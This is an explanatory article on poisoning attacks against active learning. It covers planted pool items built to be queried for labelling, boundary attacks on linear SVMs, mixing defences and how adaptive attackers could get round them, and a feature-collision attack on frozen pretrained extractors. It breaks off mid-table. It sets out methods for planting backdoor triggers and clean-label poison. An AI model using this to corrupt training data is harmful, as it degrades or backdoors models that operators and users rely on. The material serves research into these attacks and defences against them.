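# Planted items that steer which queries an active learner selects

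## How active learning chooses what to label, and who can add to the pool

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the learner chooses which unlabelled items a human should label. It exists because recordings, photographs and documents are plentiful, but labelling them takes people much longer than collecting them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking the individual sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. A learner that chooses the items it would gain most from needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. In one of the survey's examples, a classifier that separates baseball posts from hockey posts reached 81% accuracy after training on 30 labelled items it had chosen, compared with 73% when the 30 items were chosen at random.

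Anyone who can add items to the pool an active learner chooses from can design some of them to be selected for labelling. A tiny share of the pool can then become a much larger share of the labelled data. Researchers have published attacks of this kind since the early 2010s, first on simple linear classifiers and later on image-recognition networks.

### The loop

Most active learners start with a small labelled set and a pool, which is a large stock of unlabelled items. The learner trains a model on the labelled set, runs it over the pool and scores each item with an acquisition function, a rule that estimates how useful a label on that item would be. The highest-scoring items, called the queried items, go to the oracle, which is whoever supplies the labels, usually a human annotator. The learner adds the newly labelled items to its training set, retrains, rescores the rest of the pool and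 repeats until the labelling budget runs out. A learner may query one item or a batch in each round. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, a study of attacks on active learning, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a learner that queried 1% of the pool in each round until 10% was labelled.

In the stream version, items arrive one at a time, and the learner scores each on arrival and either queries it or drops it, often by comparing the score with a fixed threshold. Settles suggests this version for devices with little memory or processing power. A planted item is one that an attacker adds and has designed to be queried. In a pool, it competes with every other item for a limited number of places, and each planted item selected displaces an honest one. In a stream with a fixed threshold, a planted item only has to pass the threshold, regardless of what else arrives, and there is no limit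 on how many can pass.

In an older scheme, the learner makes up its own queries, so there is no pool for outsiders to add to. But these queries can be hard for annotators to label. When Lang and Baum tried the scheme on handwritten characters in 1992, many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol. Drawing items from real data fixed this problem. Settles wrote that queries in the stream version are sure to be sensible, "since they come from a real underlying distribution", but this is no longer assured once some of the data comes from someone who knows how the learner chooses.

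### Where the items come from

According to Settles, researchers usually assume a closed pool, one that does not change during learning. Many deployed systems cannot keep the pool closed because they receive inputs unlike their training data, and their operators use active learning to pick the new inputs most worth labelling. Zhi and colleagues designed their attack for this situation because an outsider can tamper with newly arriving data, while tampering with the original training set usually takes an insider.

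Spammers and malware writers keep changing tactics, so the labels used to train classifiers against them become outdated. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) that these classifiers therefore need active learning more than most systems do. But much of the new data comes from the people the classifier is meant to stop.

The need for scale has the same effect. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe practitioners who automate and outsource data curation because they need so much data. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, treat "found data" from untrusted sources as the normal input for a learner that has only a small dataset of its own. No one inspects the pool closely either, since leaving it unlabelled is meant to spare people that work. Carlini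 (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, made this observation about semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains directly on unlabelled items without an annotator. In active learning an annotator does look at every queried item, which is a real safeguard, but only after the learner has chosen it. Commercial labelling services such as Amazon SageMaker also use active learning, and some methods for training language models use similar rules to choose which pairs of answers people should compare.

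### Three ways to score uncertainty

The most common acquisition functions send the annotator the items for which the current model's predictions are least certain. For each item, the model assigns a probability to every class. The largest of these is p₁, and the second largest is p₂.

Least confidence is 1 − p₁, which depends only on the probability of the leading class, and the learner queries the items with the highest values. Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the learner queries the items with the lowest values, where the top two classes are nearly tied. Entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, summed over all the classes, and the learner queries the items with the highest values. For three classes, entropy ranges from 0 nats, when one class has all the probability, to about 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely.

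Two items show how far the scores can part company.

| | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Item B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Queried first | | B | A | B |

On item A, the model gives two of the three classes nearly equal probability and the third almost none. On item B, one class has a clear lead, but its probability is low and the other two remain plausible. A learner that uses margin sends A to the annotator first, while one that uses entropy or least confidence sends B. An attacker who tunes an item to rank high on one score therefore cannot assume it will rank high on another.

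How much the disagreement between the three scores protects a learner depends on the number of classes and on the item. With only two classes, the scores always agree, since each picks the item whose probability is nearest 0.5, so an attacker need not know which score a two-class filter uses. With more classes, all three still rank an item highest if every class is equally likely, but they can disagree about items whose classes are not all equally likely.

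Zhi and colleagues measured something close to this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They tuned planted images for entropy and counted how many of them each learner queried over the whole run. A learner that used entropy queried 89.4%, one that used least confidence queried 95.8%, and one that used margin queried only 35.5%. Random choice selected 8.6%. Some of the advantage did carry over to the margin learner, since it queried only 14.6% of untuned planted images. It probably queried fewer tuned images than the other two learners because, as the table explains, spreading probability across many classes raises entropy without necessarily closing the distance between the top two.

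Other acquisition functions include query by committee, which trains several models and picks the items on which they disagree most, and diversity-based rules, which select items to cover all regions of the data. Expected gradient length picks the item that would change the model most, averaged over the labels it might receive. Settles warned that this rule can overrate an item because one of its feature values is unusually large, though he did not find it a serious problem in practice. But he was writing about data nobody had tampered with, and an attacker could presumably enlarge a feature on purpose.

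### What a planted item has to achieve

In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) set out three goals for the images in their attack, which also apply to the other attacks. The learner must query the item, the annotator must give it a label useful to the attacker, and training on the item with that label must change the model as the attacker wants.

These goals conflict. An attacker can make a photograph uncertain by degrading it, but an annotator who cannot tell what it shows may refuse to label it. Adding a hidden pattern can raise the model's confidence in its answer, and then the learner may never query the item; Zhi and colleagues tuned their images largely to undo this effect. An uncertain item with an accurate label is also ordinarily useful for training, so planting one helps the learner unless something else about the item is wrong.

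### Where the useful label comes from

The simplest source is a false label, where an item that plainly belongs to one class is labelled as another. This requires a dishonest or mistaken annotator. In *Adversarial Learning*, David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) concluded that the attack in *Adversarial Active Learning* (Brad Miller et al., 2014) appears to rely on false labels, though they found its description unclear on this point. They thought frequent mislabelling unrealistic and set out to do without it.

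They instead used ambiguous items that could be labeled honestly. They shifted images of the handwritten digits 5 and 6 onto the classifier's decision boundary, where the model favors neither digit. Some of the resulting images look like a 5 and a 6 printed on top of each other. Either label is defensible, and either can move the boundary to a worse position. The attack slowed learning markedly without requiring false labels. However, the oracle in this experiment was a classifier trained on the full dataset, and it had to answer 5 or 6 every time, whereas a person might well have answered "neither".

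The remaining source is an honest label on an item with a hidden trigger. A trigger is a pattern, added to an input, that a model has learned to associate with one label. It can be a wave too faint for people to notice, or something visible but innocent-looking, such as glasses on a face. For example, an attacker who wants a model to mistake trucks for frogs can add the trigger to real photographs of frogs and place them in the pool. The annotator correctly labels them "frog". If the learner queries enough of them, the retrained model associates the trigger with that label, and the attacker can then add the trigger to a photograph of a truck to make the model label it "frog".

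Behaviour like this, which appears only when the trigger is present, is called a backdoor. It is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the trained model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Operators who check only their model's accuracy on ordinary inputs are unlikely to notice a backdoor. The digit attack is easier to notice because it makes the classifier perform badly.

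Only the false label, then, depends on a dishonest or careless annotator. A clean-label attack is poisoning in which every planted item receives the label an honest annotator would give it. The frog example is the standard kind, and the blended digits also qualify, to the extent that they have an honest label at all. Müller and Böttinger's attack is also clean-label but uses no trigger. Their planted images carry a faint distortion that makes the model process pictures of different things as if they were identical, so their correct labels contradict each other in training.

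An attacker who plants items controls the inputs but not their labels, whereas flipping labels on items already in the pool requires control of an annotator or of the stored labels. Zhi and colleagues and Müller and Böttinger both assume the attacker cannot tamper with labels. A corrupt annotator can falsify labels only for the items the learner sends them. An attacker who can both plant items and control labels can mislabel the planted items, without relying on ambiguity or triggers.

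### What the attacker knows

To design an item that will be queried, an attacker has to predict its score, which depends on the model. Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the learned parameters. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, also count knowledge of any defence around the model as white-box knowledge. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can send it inputs and see its outputs.

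Grey-box knowledge is anything in between, so two results with the same "grey-box" tag may rest on quite different assumptions. The 2019 survey gives the example of an attacker who knows the type of model and how its owners trained it, but lacks their training data and has to build a stand-in from other data. The grey-box attacker in Double-Cross does not know the type of model, but sees the probability the model gives to each class and knows the acquisition function. The black-box attacker in the same work sees only the predicted label. Müller and Böttinger assume an attacker who knows the publicly available network that processes the images first, but neither the classifier on top of it nor the acquisition function.

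Active learning makes an attack harder because the model changes with every round. David Miller and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an outsider would have to probe the system again between rounds, before the next labels arrived, and that the number of probes grows with the number of features. They considered full knowledge of the classifier realistic only if it is public or the attacker is an insider. By 2019, Miller and his co-authors were more willing to assume full knowledge, because secrecy is an unreliable defence, but they still doubted that an attacker would also know the details of a separate detector. An attack that needs the current parameters at every round is a far smaller threat to a private system than one that needs only a published component.

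### Enrichment

The selection rate is the fraction of planted items that the learner queries. It can mislead on its own, because a learner that queries half its pool will query about half of any planted items, even if they were not designed to be selected. Enrichment corrects for this by dividing the planted items' share of the queried set by their share of the pool.

Let the pool hold N items, of which m are planted, and let the learner query n items, of which k are planted. Then

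enrichment = (k/n) ÷ (m/N) = (k/m) ÷ (n/N).

Enrichment is the selection rate of the planted items divided by the overall selection rate. For example, a learner might query 500 items from a pool of 10,000 that contains 100 planted items. If 60 of the queried items are planted, the planted items' selection rate is 60% and the overall rate is 5%, so enrichment is 12. Dividing the planted items' share of the queried set (12%) by their share of the pool (1%) gives the same answer. Random choice would select about five planted items among the 500, for an enrichment of about 1.

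In one experiment by Müller and Böttinger, the learner made 500 queries and selected all 500 planted images, so it got no new honest data. Random choice would have selected 12.6% of the planted images, which makes the enrichment about 7.9. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhi and colleagues, planted images made up 0.5% of the pool, and the learner labelled 10% of the pool. Selection by entropy picked 89.4% of the planted images, an enrichment of nearly 9, and they made up about 4.5% of the new labels.

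Enrichment also cannot exceed N/n, because the selection rate cannot exceed 100%. This limit is 20 in the worked example and would be 2 for a learner that queried half its pool. An attacker can therefore gain more from having items selected when the learner queries a smaller share of its pool.

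## Planting points on the decision boundary of a linear classifier

Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012) called attacks on the selection step "sampling attacks" in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*. They had in mind intrusion detection and spam filtering, where a classifier separates hostile network traffic or email from harmless. They modeled the contest between learner and attacker as a game and proposed an adding attack and a deleting attack. They tested a learner built on naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature of an item as separate evidence for or against a class. Both attacks reduced its sampling efficiency, so the classifier learned less from the same amount of annotation.

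A contributor to a pool can add items more easily than delete them. A spammer can hold back the emails most useful for training the filter, but removing other people's emails requires access to the stored data. The attack that appeared two years later adds items to the pool.

### The 2014 attack and the objections to it

*Adversarial Active Learning*, a paper on open problems by Brad Miller and his co-authors, distinguishes between vulnerabilities that come from assumptions specific to active learning and older vulnerabilities that active learning amplifies. A plausible example of such an assumption is that items near the decision boundary got there by chance. Ordinary poisoning is an older problem, but it probably gets worse when labels are scarce, because a labelled item added to ten others makes up an eleventh of the training data. The paper also presents SALT, a software testbed for active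 learning experiments with an adversary.

The attack targets a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features, placed as far as possible from the nearest labelled points on either side. A learner that uses uncertainty sampling queries the pool item closest to the line, so it would query an item exactly on the line first. David Miller and colleagues, a separate group at Penn State, describe the attack in their 2017 critique. In each round the attacker adds one new point close to the line, choosing the point that would reduce accuracy most once the oracle had labelled it.

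To know which point would reduce accuracy most, the attacker has to know the true joint distribution of features and classes. The critics called this assumption "wholly unrealistic even for an inside attacker". People train classifiers largely because they don't have that distribution, and anyone who did could derive the best possible classifier without training. The critics also objected to the assumption that the attacker knows the exact boundary after every round, and said that using only two features in the demonstration made it hard to see how much probing it would take to find that boundary.

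Miller and colleagues also objected that the 2014 paper appears to rely on false labels. As they read it, the oracle's answers on planted points match neither the best possible classifier nor random draws from the true class probabilities. They softened this objection in their 2019 survey, where they still expected oracles to be accurate as a rule but accepted the 2014 assumption as reasonable when the annotator is unreliable or working for the attacker.

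### What a false label adds

David Miller's group reused the two-dimensional problem from the 2014 paper. Class 1 is centred on (x, y) = (2, 0) and class 2 on (−2, 0). Both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and they are equally common.

The true probability that a point belongs to class 1 follows from the ratio of the two densities. The y terms cancel, since both clouds have the same height and spread, and the logarithm of the ratio is

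½[(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] = 4x.

With equal class sizes this gives

P(class 1 | x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)).

The probability of class 1 is 0.50 at x = 0, 0.73 at x = 0.25, 0.88 at x = 0.5 and 0.98 at x = 1. The best boundary is therefore the vertical line x = 0. It still misclassifies 2.3% of points because the clouds overlap slightly. The oracle in the 2017 experiment labeled every point to the right of the line "class 1" and every point to the left "class 2", which is the most accurate labeling possible.

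In a version of the problem small enough to work by hand, the learner has only two labelled points, a class 1 point at (3, 0) and a class 2 point at (−2, 0). The SVM puts its line halfway between them, at x = 0.5, which is a little too far right. An attacker plants a point where the line crosses the x axis, the oracle labels it, and the SVM moves its line. The attacker then plants another point where the new line crosses the axis. The table shows four such points, once with an honest oracle and once with an oracle that always answers "class 2".

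| Planted points labelled | Honest labels: line at x = | Error | False labels: line at x = | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.7% | 0.50 | 3.7% |
| 1 | −0.75 | 5.4% | 1.75 | 20.1% |
| 2 | −0.13 | 2.4% | 2.38 | 32.3% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2.5% | 2.69 | 37.7% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 2.84 | 40.0% |

If the labels are correct, the attacker's points help the learner. Each label shows which side of the learner's line the true boundary is on, so the learner closes in on x = 0 by binary search. If the labels are false, each one moves the line further in the wrong direction, and it never comes back. This is presumably why the 2014 attack needed false labels.

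### How an honest label can tilt the line

The attacker in the table always planted points on the x axis. Planting them elsewhere on the decision boundary makes honest labels harmful, at least for a while.

In the earlier example with two labelled points and the line x = 0.5, an attacker could plant a point at (0.5, 2.5). The learner queries it because it lies on the line. The point is to the right of x = 0, so its honest label is class 1, which has a true probability of 0.88. The SVM must now separate (3, 0) and (0.5, 2.5) from (−2, 0) with the widest possible gap. The line that does this is x + y = 0.5, which leans 45 degrees from the vertical and is equally far from all three labelled points. Although every label is honest, the error rises from 3.7% to 9.1%.

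The label was correct, but the point's position made it a poor training example. Height is unrelated to class in this problem, and the only class 1 example near the boundary is high up, so the SVM learns to associate high points with class 1. Random sampling would soon have selected high class 2 points too.

The effect of the second planted point depends on where the attacker puts it. Take two ordinary class 2 points, (−1.5, 0) and (−2.5, 1), which are equally far from the tilted line. Moving each perpendicularly onto the line gives (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, 2). The learner is equally uncertain about these new points, and an honest oracle labels both class 2 because they are to the left of x = 0. Planting (−0.5, 1) shifts the line to x + y = 1.75 and raises the error to 22%. Planting (−1.5, 2) instead turns the line almost vertical, to 4x + y = 0.25, and reduces the error to 2.6%, which is lower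 than before the attack began.

When a learner starts with only two labelled points, each new one has an exaggerated effect. The learner in the 2017 experiment started with ten, five from each class, so a single planted point would usually have moved its line less. An attacker restricted to honest labels still needs a way to tell damaging points from helpful ones. The attacker can't use the error rates above, because calculating them requires the true distribution, which the critics said no attacker would have.

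### Picking the least useful point

David Miller's group replaced that knowledge with an estimate the attacker can make from the classifier. Their attacker has the same information as the learner: the labelled set, the pool and the current boundary. The attack has two steps in each round.

The attacker begins by projecting every point in the labelled set and the pool onto the boundary, that is, moving each one straight across to the nearest place on it. If the boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0, where w lists the weight the classifier gives each feature and b is a constant, the projection of x is

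x′ = x − [(w·x + b) / ‖w‖²] w.

This produces many candidates, all as uncertain as a point can be. The attacker then calculates each candidate's expected utility and adds the one with the lowest value to the pool.

Expected utility is an estimate of how good the classifier will be after it learns a point's label. The 2017 paper takes the measure from Hospedales, Gong and Xiang, in *A Unifying Theory of Active Discovery and Learning* (2012). Let p be the probabilities the current classifier gives, and let p′ be the probabilities it would give after retraining with point i added under a supposed label yᵢ. The utility of point i is

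U(i) = Σ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) × (1/N) × [A + B], summed over the possible labels yᵢ,

where N is the number of labelled and unlabelled points together, and

A = Σ p′(yⱼ | xⱼ), over the labelled points and i itself,

B = Σ Σ p(yⱼ | xⱼ) p′(yⱼ | xⱼ), over the remaining unlabelled points and their possible labels.

To apply the formula, the learner assumes the oracle will give one of the two labels, retrains the classifier with that label, and scores the result. On labelled points, the score is the probability the retrained classifier gives to the known label, and on unlabelled points it is how closely the retrained classifier agrees with the current one. The learner then repeats this for the other label and averages the two scores, weighting each by the probability the current classifier gives to that label.

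Suppose the current classifier gives an unlabelled point a 0.9 probability of being class 1. If the retrained classifier also gives 0.9, their agreement on that point is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement drops to 0.50 if the retrained classifier gives 0.5 and to 0.18 if it gives 0.1, and rises to 0.90 if it gives 1. Utility is high when a new label would make the classifier surer of its current predictions, and low when the label would overturn them.

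With this measure, an attacker can look for a point that is disruptive on average without knowing which label the oracle will give. On the boundary, the classifier assigns both labels about equal probability, so a candidate's utility is roughly the plain average of the two outcomes. The search takes modest compute for a small linear classifier. With 190 points in the pool and ten in the labelled set, the attacker has 200 candidates in the first round and retrains the SVM twice for each, or 400 times. The same search on a large neural network would take a great deal of compute.

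As a measure of harm, it has the weakness of comparing the retrained classifier with the current one and not with the truth. Overturning a good classifier's predictions does damage, but a classifier trained on ten points may well make wrong predictions. The attacker will therefore sometimes plant a point like (−1.5, 2) that improves the classifier.

Unlike the 2014 version, this attacker does without the true distribution and false labels, but it still knows the boundary. David Miller's group gave their own attacker this knowledge despite their earlier objection.

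### A short delay in two dimensions, a longer one on digits

For the two-dimensional experiment, the group generated 105 points from each class. They used ten points as the starting labelled set, another ten to convert the SVM's outputs into probabilities, and the other 190 as the pool. They measured the error on a further 400 points. The learner queried one point at a time and retrained after each.

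In a single run with strict uncertainty sampling, the learner queried the attacker's point in every round, and after nine queries its line was visibly tilted away from the vertical. Averaged over ten runs, the attack raised the error for about the first 15 queries, after which the learner recovered and reached a good boundary. The authors concluded that the attack "only delays convergence" and suggested that false labels would probably have made the damage last. They also noted that further planted points may help refine the boundary once it is close to the best one, as the honest columns of the table above suggest.

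The second experiment used images of 5s and 6s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The set-up was otherwise the same: 105 images of each digit, ten labelled at the start, one query at a time and ten runs, with 918 separate images for testing. The attack again worked by slowing the learner down, but the delay was much larger than in the two-dimensional experiment.

Part of the reason is probably the number of features. A line in two dimensions can be wrong in very few ways, and a handful of honest labels corrects them. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the classifier has to learn 784 weights from ten images and whatever it queries next. An attacker can tilt this boundary in far more directions, and a later label that corrects one tilt may not correct the others. Two experiments cannot establish this, because the digits and the clouds also differ in other ways. For example,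 a flat boundary can perfectly separate the digit classes but not the clouds.

The projection formula also explains why some planted digits looked like a 5 printed over a 6. The weights of a linear SVM are a combination of training images, with those of one digit added and those of the other subtracted. Moving a 5 to the boundary therefore removes some of its 5-like features and mixes in some of a 6's. The resulting digit can look odd to a person, unlike a planted point in the two-dimensional problem, which looks like any other point. David Miller's group had criticised earlier attacks for ignoring that annotators can reject such items, though their own oracle had no such option. If annotators rejected the blended digits, the attack would still waste their time but would no longer put misleading points into the training set.

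Strict uncertainty sampling was the best rule the group tried on the digits when there was no attacker, and the worst when there was one. Giving it up entirely would keep an operator safe during an attack but reduce accuracy the rest of the time, so the group looked for a rule in between.

### Mixing two selection rules

They proposed choosing the selection rule at random before each query. With probability p, the learner uses a second rule, either highest expected utility or random choice. Otherwise, it uses uncertainty sampling as before. The attacker can still put a point at the front of the uncertainty queue but can no longer be sure the learner will use that queue.

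Suppose that a planted point always wins when the learner uses uncertainty sampling, as it did in the digit experiment, and let q be the chance that the second rule picks a planted point. The attacker's expected share of the queries is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × q.

If the second rule never picks planted points, q is zero and the share is simply 1 − p.

| p | Share if q = 0 | Share if q = 0.2 | Share if q = 0.5 |
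|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 80% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 40% | 63% |

These figures are averages. At p = 0.75 and q = 0, an attacker can expect to get five of the first 20 queries, but will get eight or more in about one run in ten.

If planted points taught the learner nothing, a learner using strict uncertainty sampling would never improve. With mixing, honest points make up a share p of its queries, so getting 30 useful labels would take 120 queries at p = 0.25, 60 at p = 0.5 and 40 at p = 0.75. Real planted points can help or harm the learner, so these figures are a rough guide to how quickly the delay shrinks as p rises.

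Enrichment also shrinks. The attacker adds one point per round, so after 20 rounds the learner has chosen from 210 points, of which 20 were planted. If it queried all 20, enrichment is 10.5, the highest possible value. At p = 0.75 with q = 0, it is about 2.6. After 50 rounds, these figures fall to 4.8 and 1.2, so in the second case the learner queries only slightly more planted points than it would by choosing at random.

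The experiments, which used expected utility as the second rule, fit this pattern. The group tried values of p from 0.25 to 0.75. Under attack, the error fell faster as p rose, on both the clouds and the digits, and at p = 0.75 the error on the digits fell quickly and steadily. Without an attack, the choice among these values made little difference. Strict uncertainty sampling was still the best rule for the digits without an attack, so mixing performs worse there, but the group judged the loss to be small.

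### Why not use the second rule alone

If less uncertainty sampling is better under attack, the learner could drop it entirely by setting p to 1. With expected utility as the query rule, this reduced the error faster than any other rule in the early rounds. The attack barely affected it because the attacker plants the candidate with the lowest expected utility, while the learner queries the point with the highest.

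But the learner then settled on a worse boundary than it should have, with or without an attack. On the clouds, the authors noticed that it drew many of its queries from a single class, which left the classifier lopsided. They did not explain why. The measure favours labels that confirm existing predictions, which may have contributed, because a learner can keep collecting confirmations from a class it already recognises. The authors suggested modifying the rule to keep queries in line with the estimated class proportions, but left this for later work.

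Random choice held up well against the attack because one planted point among 191 has about a 0.5% chance of being the next query. Over the first 30 rounds, a learner choosing at random would query between two and three planted points, compared with 30 under strict uncertainty sampling. But random choice gives up most of the benefit of active learning. On the clouds, it never became as accurate as the mixed rules, and on the digits it did poorly when there was no attack.

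The authors also kept some uncertainty sampling because it is good at discovering classes nobody has labelled yet. In security work these can be the most important ones to find, since a new kind of malware starts out as a class with no examples. Hospedales and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, which they call active discovery, where the aim is to find at least one instance of each rare class with as few labels as possible. This is a reasonable argument for mixing, but the 2017 experiments could not test it because both had exactly two classes and the learner had examples of each from the start.

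### An attacker who knows about the mixing

David Miller's group tested every rule against the same attacker, which planted the least useful boundary point each round whether the learner used uncertainty sampling always, sometimes or never. Their results show that mixing uncertainty sampling with another rule weakens an attack designed for a learner that does not mix. They do not show how well mixing would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

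The 2019 survey calls an attack "reactive" if it exploits knowledge of a defence, and gives an example from ordinary data poisoning. One research group proposed removing outliers from the data before training. The same researchers later found that an attacker who knows about the filter can place poisoned points close together, so that none looks like an outlier, and still reduce accuracy significantly. In the survey's view, this result overstated the damage, because the attacker had access to the test set used to measure it. Even so, the defence did much worse against an attacker who had taken it into account.

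How an attacker would adapt to mixing depends on the second rule. If that rule is random choice, the attacker can overcome it by planting many points. Even at one planted point per round, the unqueried ones accumulate, and after 100 rounds of purely random choice they would make up about 40% of the pool. At ten points per round, they would make up half the pool within 20 rounds. In the formula above, q would then be about 0.5, and mixing at p = 0.75 would leave the attacker with 63% of the queries instead of 25%. Planting many points is easier to notice than planting a single well-placed one, but it requires no knowledge of the classifier.

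Selecting queries by expected utility makes it harder for an attacker to make the classifier inaccurate, since a point has to look helpful to be queried. But expected utility estimates accuracy on the data the learner already has, and a backdoor does not affect that accuracy, so the measure cannot detect a backdoor. Mixing in a rule based on expected utility would therefore not reliably keep q near zero.

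The version of the mixed rule in the 2019 survey may be easier to exploit than the original. Miller and his co-authors suggest that the learner choose at random among several criteria: the most uncertain item, the most outlying item, a random item, and the item most likely to belong to a category of special interest. They argue that this serves several purposes, and it does make any single planted item less likely to succeed. But an attacker can aim a different item at each criterion. Planting the most outlying item in a pool takes no skill, and items that strongly resemble the category of interest may not be hard to make either. If the learner used all four criteria equally often, an attacker whose items ranked first on three of them would get at least 75% of the queries. Many of those queries might only waste a label, since an annotator can mark an outlier as belonging to no known class.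 *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, still lists mixing in some random selection as a defence for active learning that should significantly reduce the number of the attacker's items that get labelled.

In practice, the attacker's need to know the boundary probably protects a private system more than mixing does. In the two-dimensional problem, a pool of 190 honest points has about five within 0.25 standard deviations of the best line, and the nearest is typically about 0.05 away. A planted point must be closer than that to be queried first, so the attacker must locate the line at least that precisely, and do so again after every label. Honest points near the line become scarcer as the learner queries them, which relaxes the requirement somewhat. The same figures support another of the 2017 objections, that a simple anomaly detector could catch the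 2014 attack, because after 15 rounds the attacker would have added 15 points to a strip that normally holds about five.

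## Making planted images look identical to a frozen feature extractor

An attacker who plants points on a classifier's boundary has to find that boundary again after every new label. In 2021, Müller and Böttinger published an attack that avoids this problem. It targets learners built on a public neural network that stays fixed, so the attacker can prepare every planted item in advance.

These learners use transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one task for another. A large pre-trained network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50, a popular image network, turns a 32-by-32-pixel image into 2,048 features. The operator then trains a small classifier, the head, on these features. ResNet-50 has more than 25 million weights, too many to adjust safely with a few hundred labels, so operators with little data often freeze the extractor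 and train only the head.

A frozen extractor gives an image the same features in every round, and anyone with a copy of the extractor can compute them. The attacker therefore does not need the head or the acquisition function.

### Steering different images to the same features

Let f(x) be the features of image x. For each image, the attacker looks for a small change d that minimises

‖f(x + d) − m‖ + β‖d‖,

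where m is a fixed list of features, the same for every planted image. The first term pulls the image's features towards m. The second keeps the change small, so that an annotator still sees the original picture, and the constant β sets the balance between the two. The head then receives nearly the same numbers for a bird as for a horse.

Security researchers call this a feature collision. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) traces the technique to a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues, who made a planted image's features match those of a specific test image so that the model would misclassify the test image. Goldblum and colleagues note that such attacks suit transfer learning, where the extractor often stays frozen. Müller and Böttinger instead made the planted images' features match each other.

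They set every number in m to zero, partly because this made the minimisation easier. Ordinary images also rarely have all-zero features, so a head trained on them should be unsure about images that do. Zero worked better than a list of ones or the average features of the data. Starting from images whose features were already close to zero helped further, as did planting equal numbers from each class.

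Each planted item took one to two minutes to make on a laptop processor, so 500 would take 10 to 16 hours. The procedure reduced its objective by at least 98% on average, leaving the features close to, but not exactly, zero.

### Why more labels do not reduce the uncertainty

Consider a head with a single layer. For an image with features z, it gives each class k a score

sₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ,

where wₖ lists the weights for that class and bₖ is a constant called the bias. The probability of class k is e^(sₖ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. If z is zero, the weights drop out and the score is just bₖ. The head therefore makes the same prediction for every planted image, whatever the image shows.

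Biases usually start at zero, and a small, roughly balanced set of labels changes them little. The first prediction for a planted image is therefore close to 10% for each of ten classes. Its entropy is close to the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. An ordinary image that could equally be a cat or a dog has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the learner queries the planted images first.

Labelling an ordinary item usually makes the model surer about similar items, and the learner moves on. Here the annotator labels one planted image "bird" and the next "horse", and both labels are correct. Suppose that nₖ of the n planted images labelled so far belong to class k. Their contribution to the training loss is

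−Σ nₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability the head gives class k at zero features. The derivative with respect to bₖ is n·pₖ − nₖ, which is zero when pₖ = nₖ/n. The best available prediction is thus the mixture of labels the annotator has given. Honest items also influence the biases, but with 2,048 weights per class the head can usually fit a few honest labels through the weights.

The entropy at this point depends only on the mixture, as the table shows for ten classes.

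| Planted images labelled so far | Best prediction at zero features | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 frogs | Frog, 100% | 0 |
| 250 frogs and 250 trucks | Frog 50%, truck 50% | 0.69 |
| 250 frogs, the rest spread over the other nine classes | Frog 50%, others about 6% each | 1.79 |
| 50 from each class | 10% each | 2.30 |

If the planted images were all frogs, the head would learn to label them from the annotator's first few answers, and the attack would fail. With balanced classes, the head is as unsure after the 500th label as it was at the start. *Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning* (2021) separates uncertainty that more labels can reduce from genuine ambiguity, such as a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9, and warns that uncertainty-based rules may query too many ambiguous items. The planted images are clear to a person but maximally ambiguous to the head, because the frozen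 extractor makes them look identical.

The argument is weakest just after the learner receives its first label for a planted image. If the head fitted that label perfectly, it would classify every planted image as, for example, a frog, and the learner would stop querying them. The head is unlikely to fit it that well, because only the biases can respond to an image whose features are all zero, and the frog bias would have to rise 4.4 above the other nine to bring the probability from 10% to 90%. Müller and Böttinger also stopped training early to avoid overfitting. A learner that queries in batches would get labels from several classes at once, which helps the attacker.

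The experiments used only entropy as the acquisition function. Least confidence and margin also score an even spread over the classes as most uncertain, so the attack should work on them too, as long as the mixture stays roughly balanced.

### What happened in the experiments

Müller and Böttinger used three datasets with ten classes each: STL10 (96-by-96-pixel photographs), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs) and a set of short spoken commands that they describe as part of Google's AudioSet. They extracted image features with ResNet-50 and sound features with YAMNet, a public audio network. They made the planted items from data that came from the same source as the pool but did not overlap with it.

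Each learner started with 20 clean labels. The attackers planted 500 items in the pool, and the learner made 500 queries. The researchers used the datasets' own labels in place of an annotator. They published example images and all the audio as evidence that people would not notice the changes, but did not test this on annotators.

| Dataset | Layers in head | Planted items queried | Expected by chance | Honest items queried | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
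|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 1 | 100% | 12.6% | 0 | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 1.3% | 0 | 43.2% | 26.7% |
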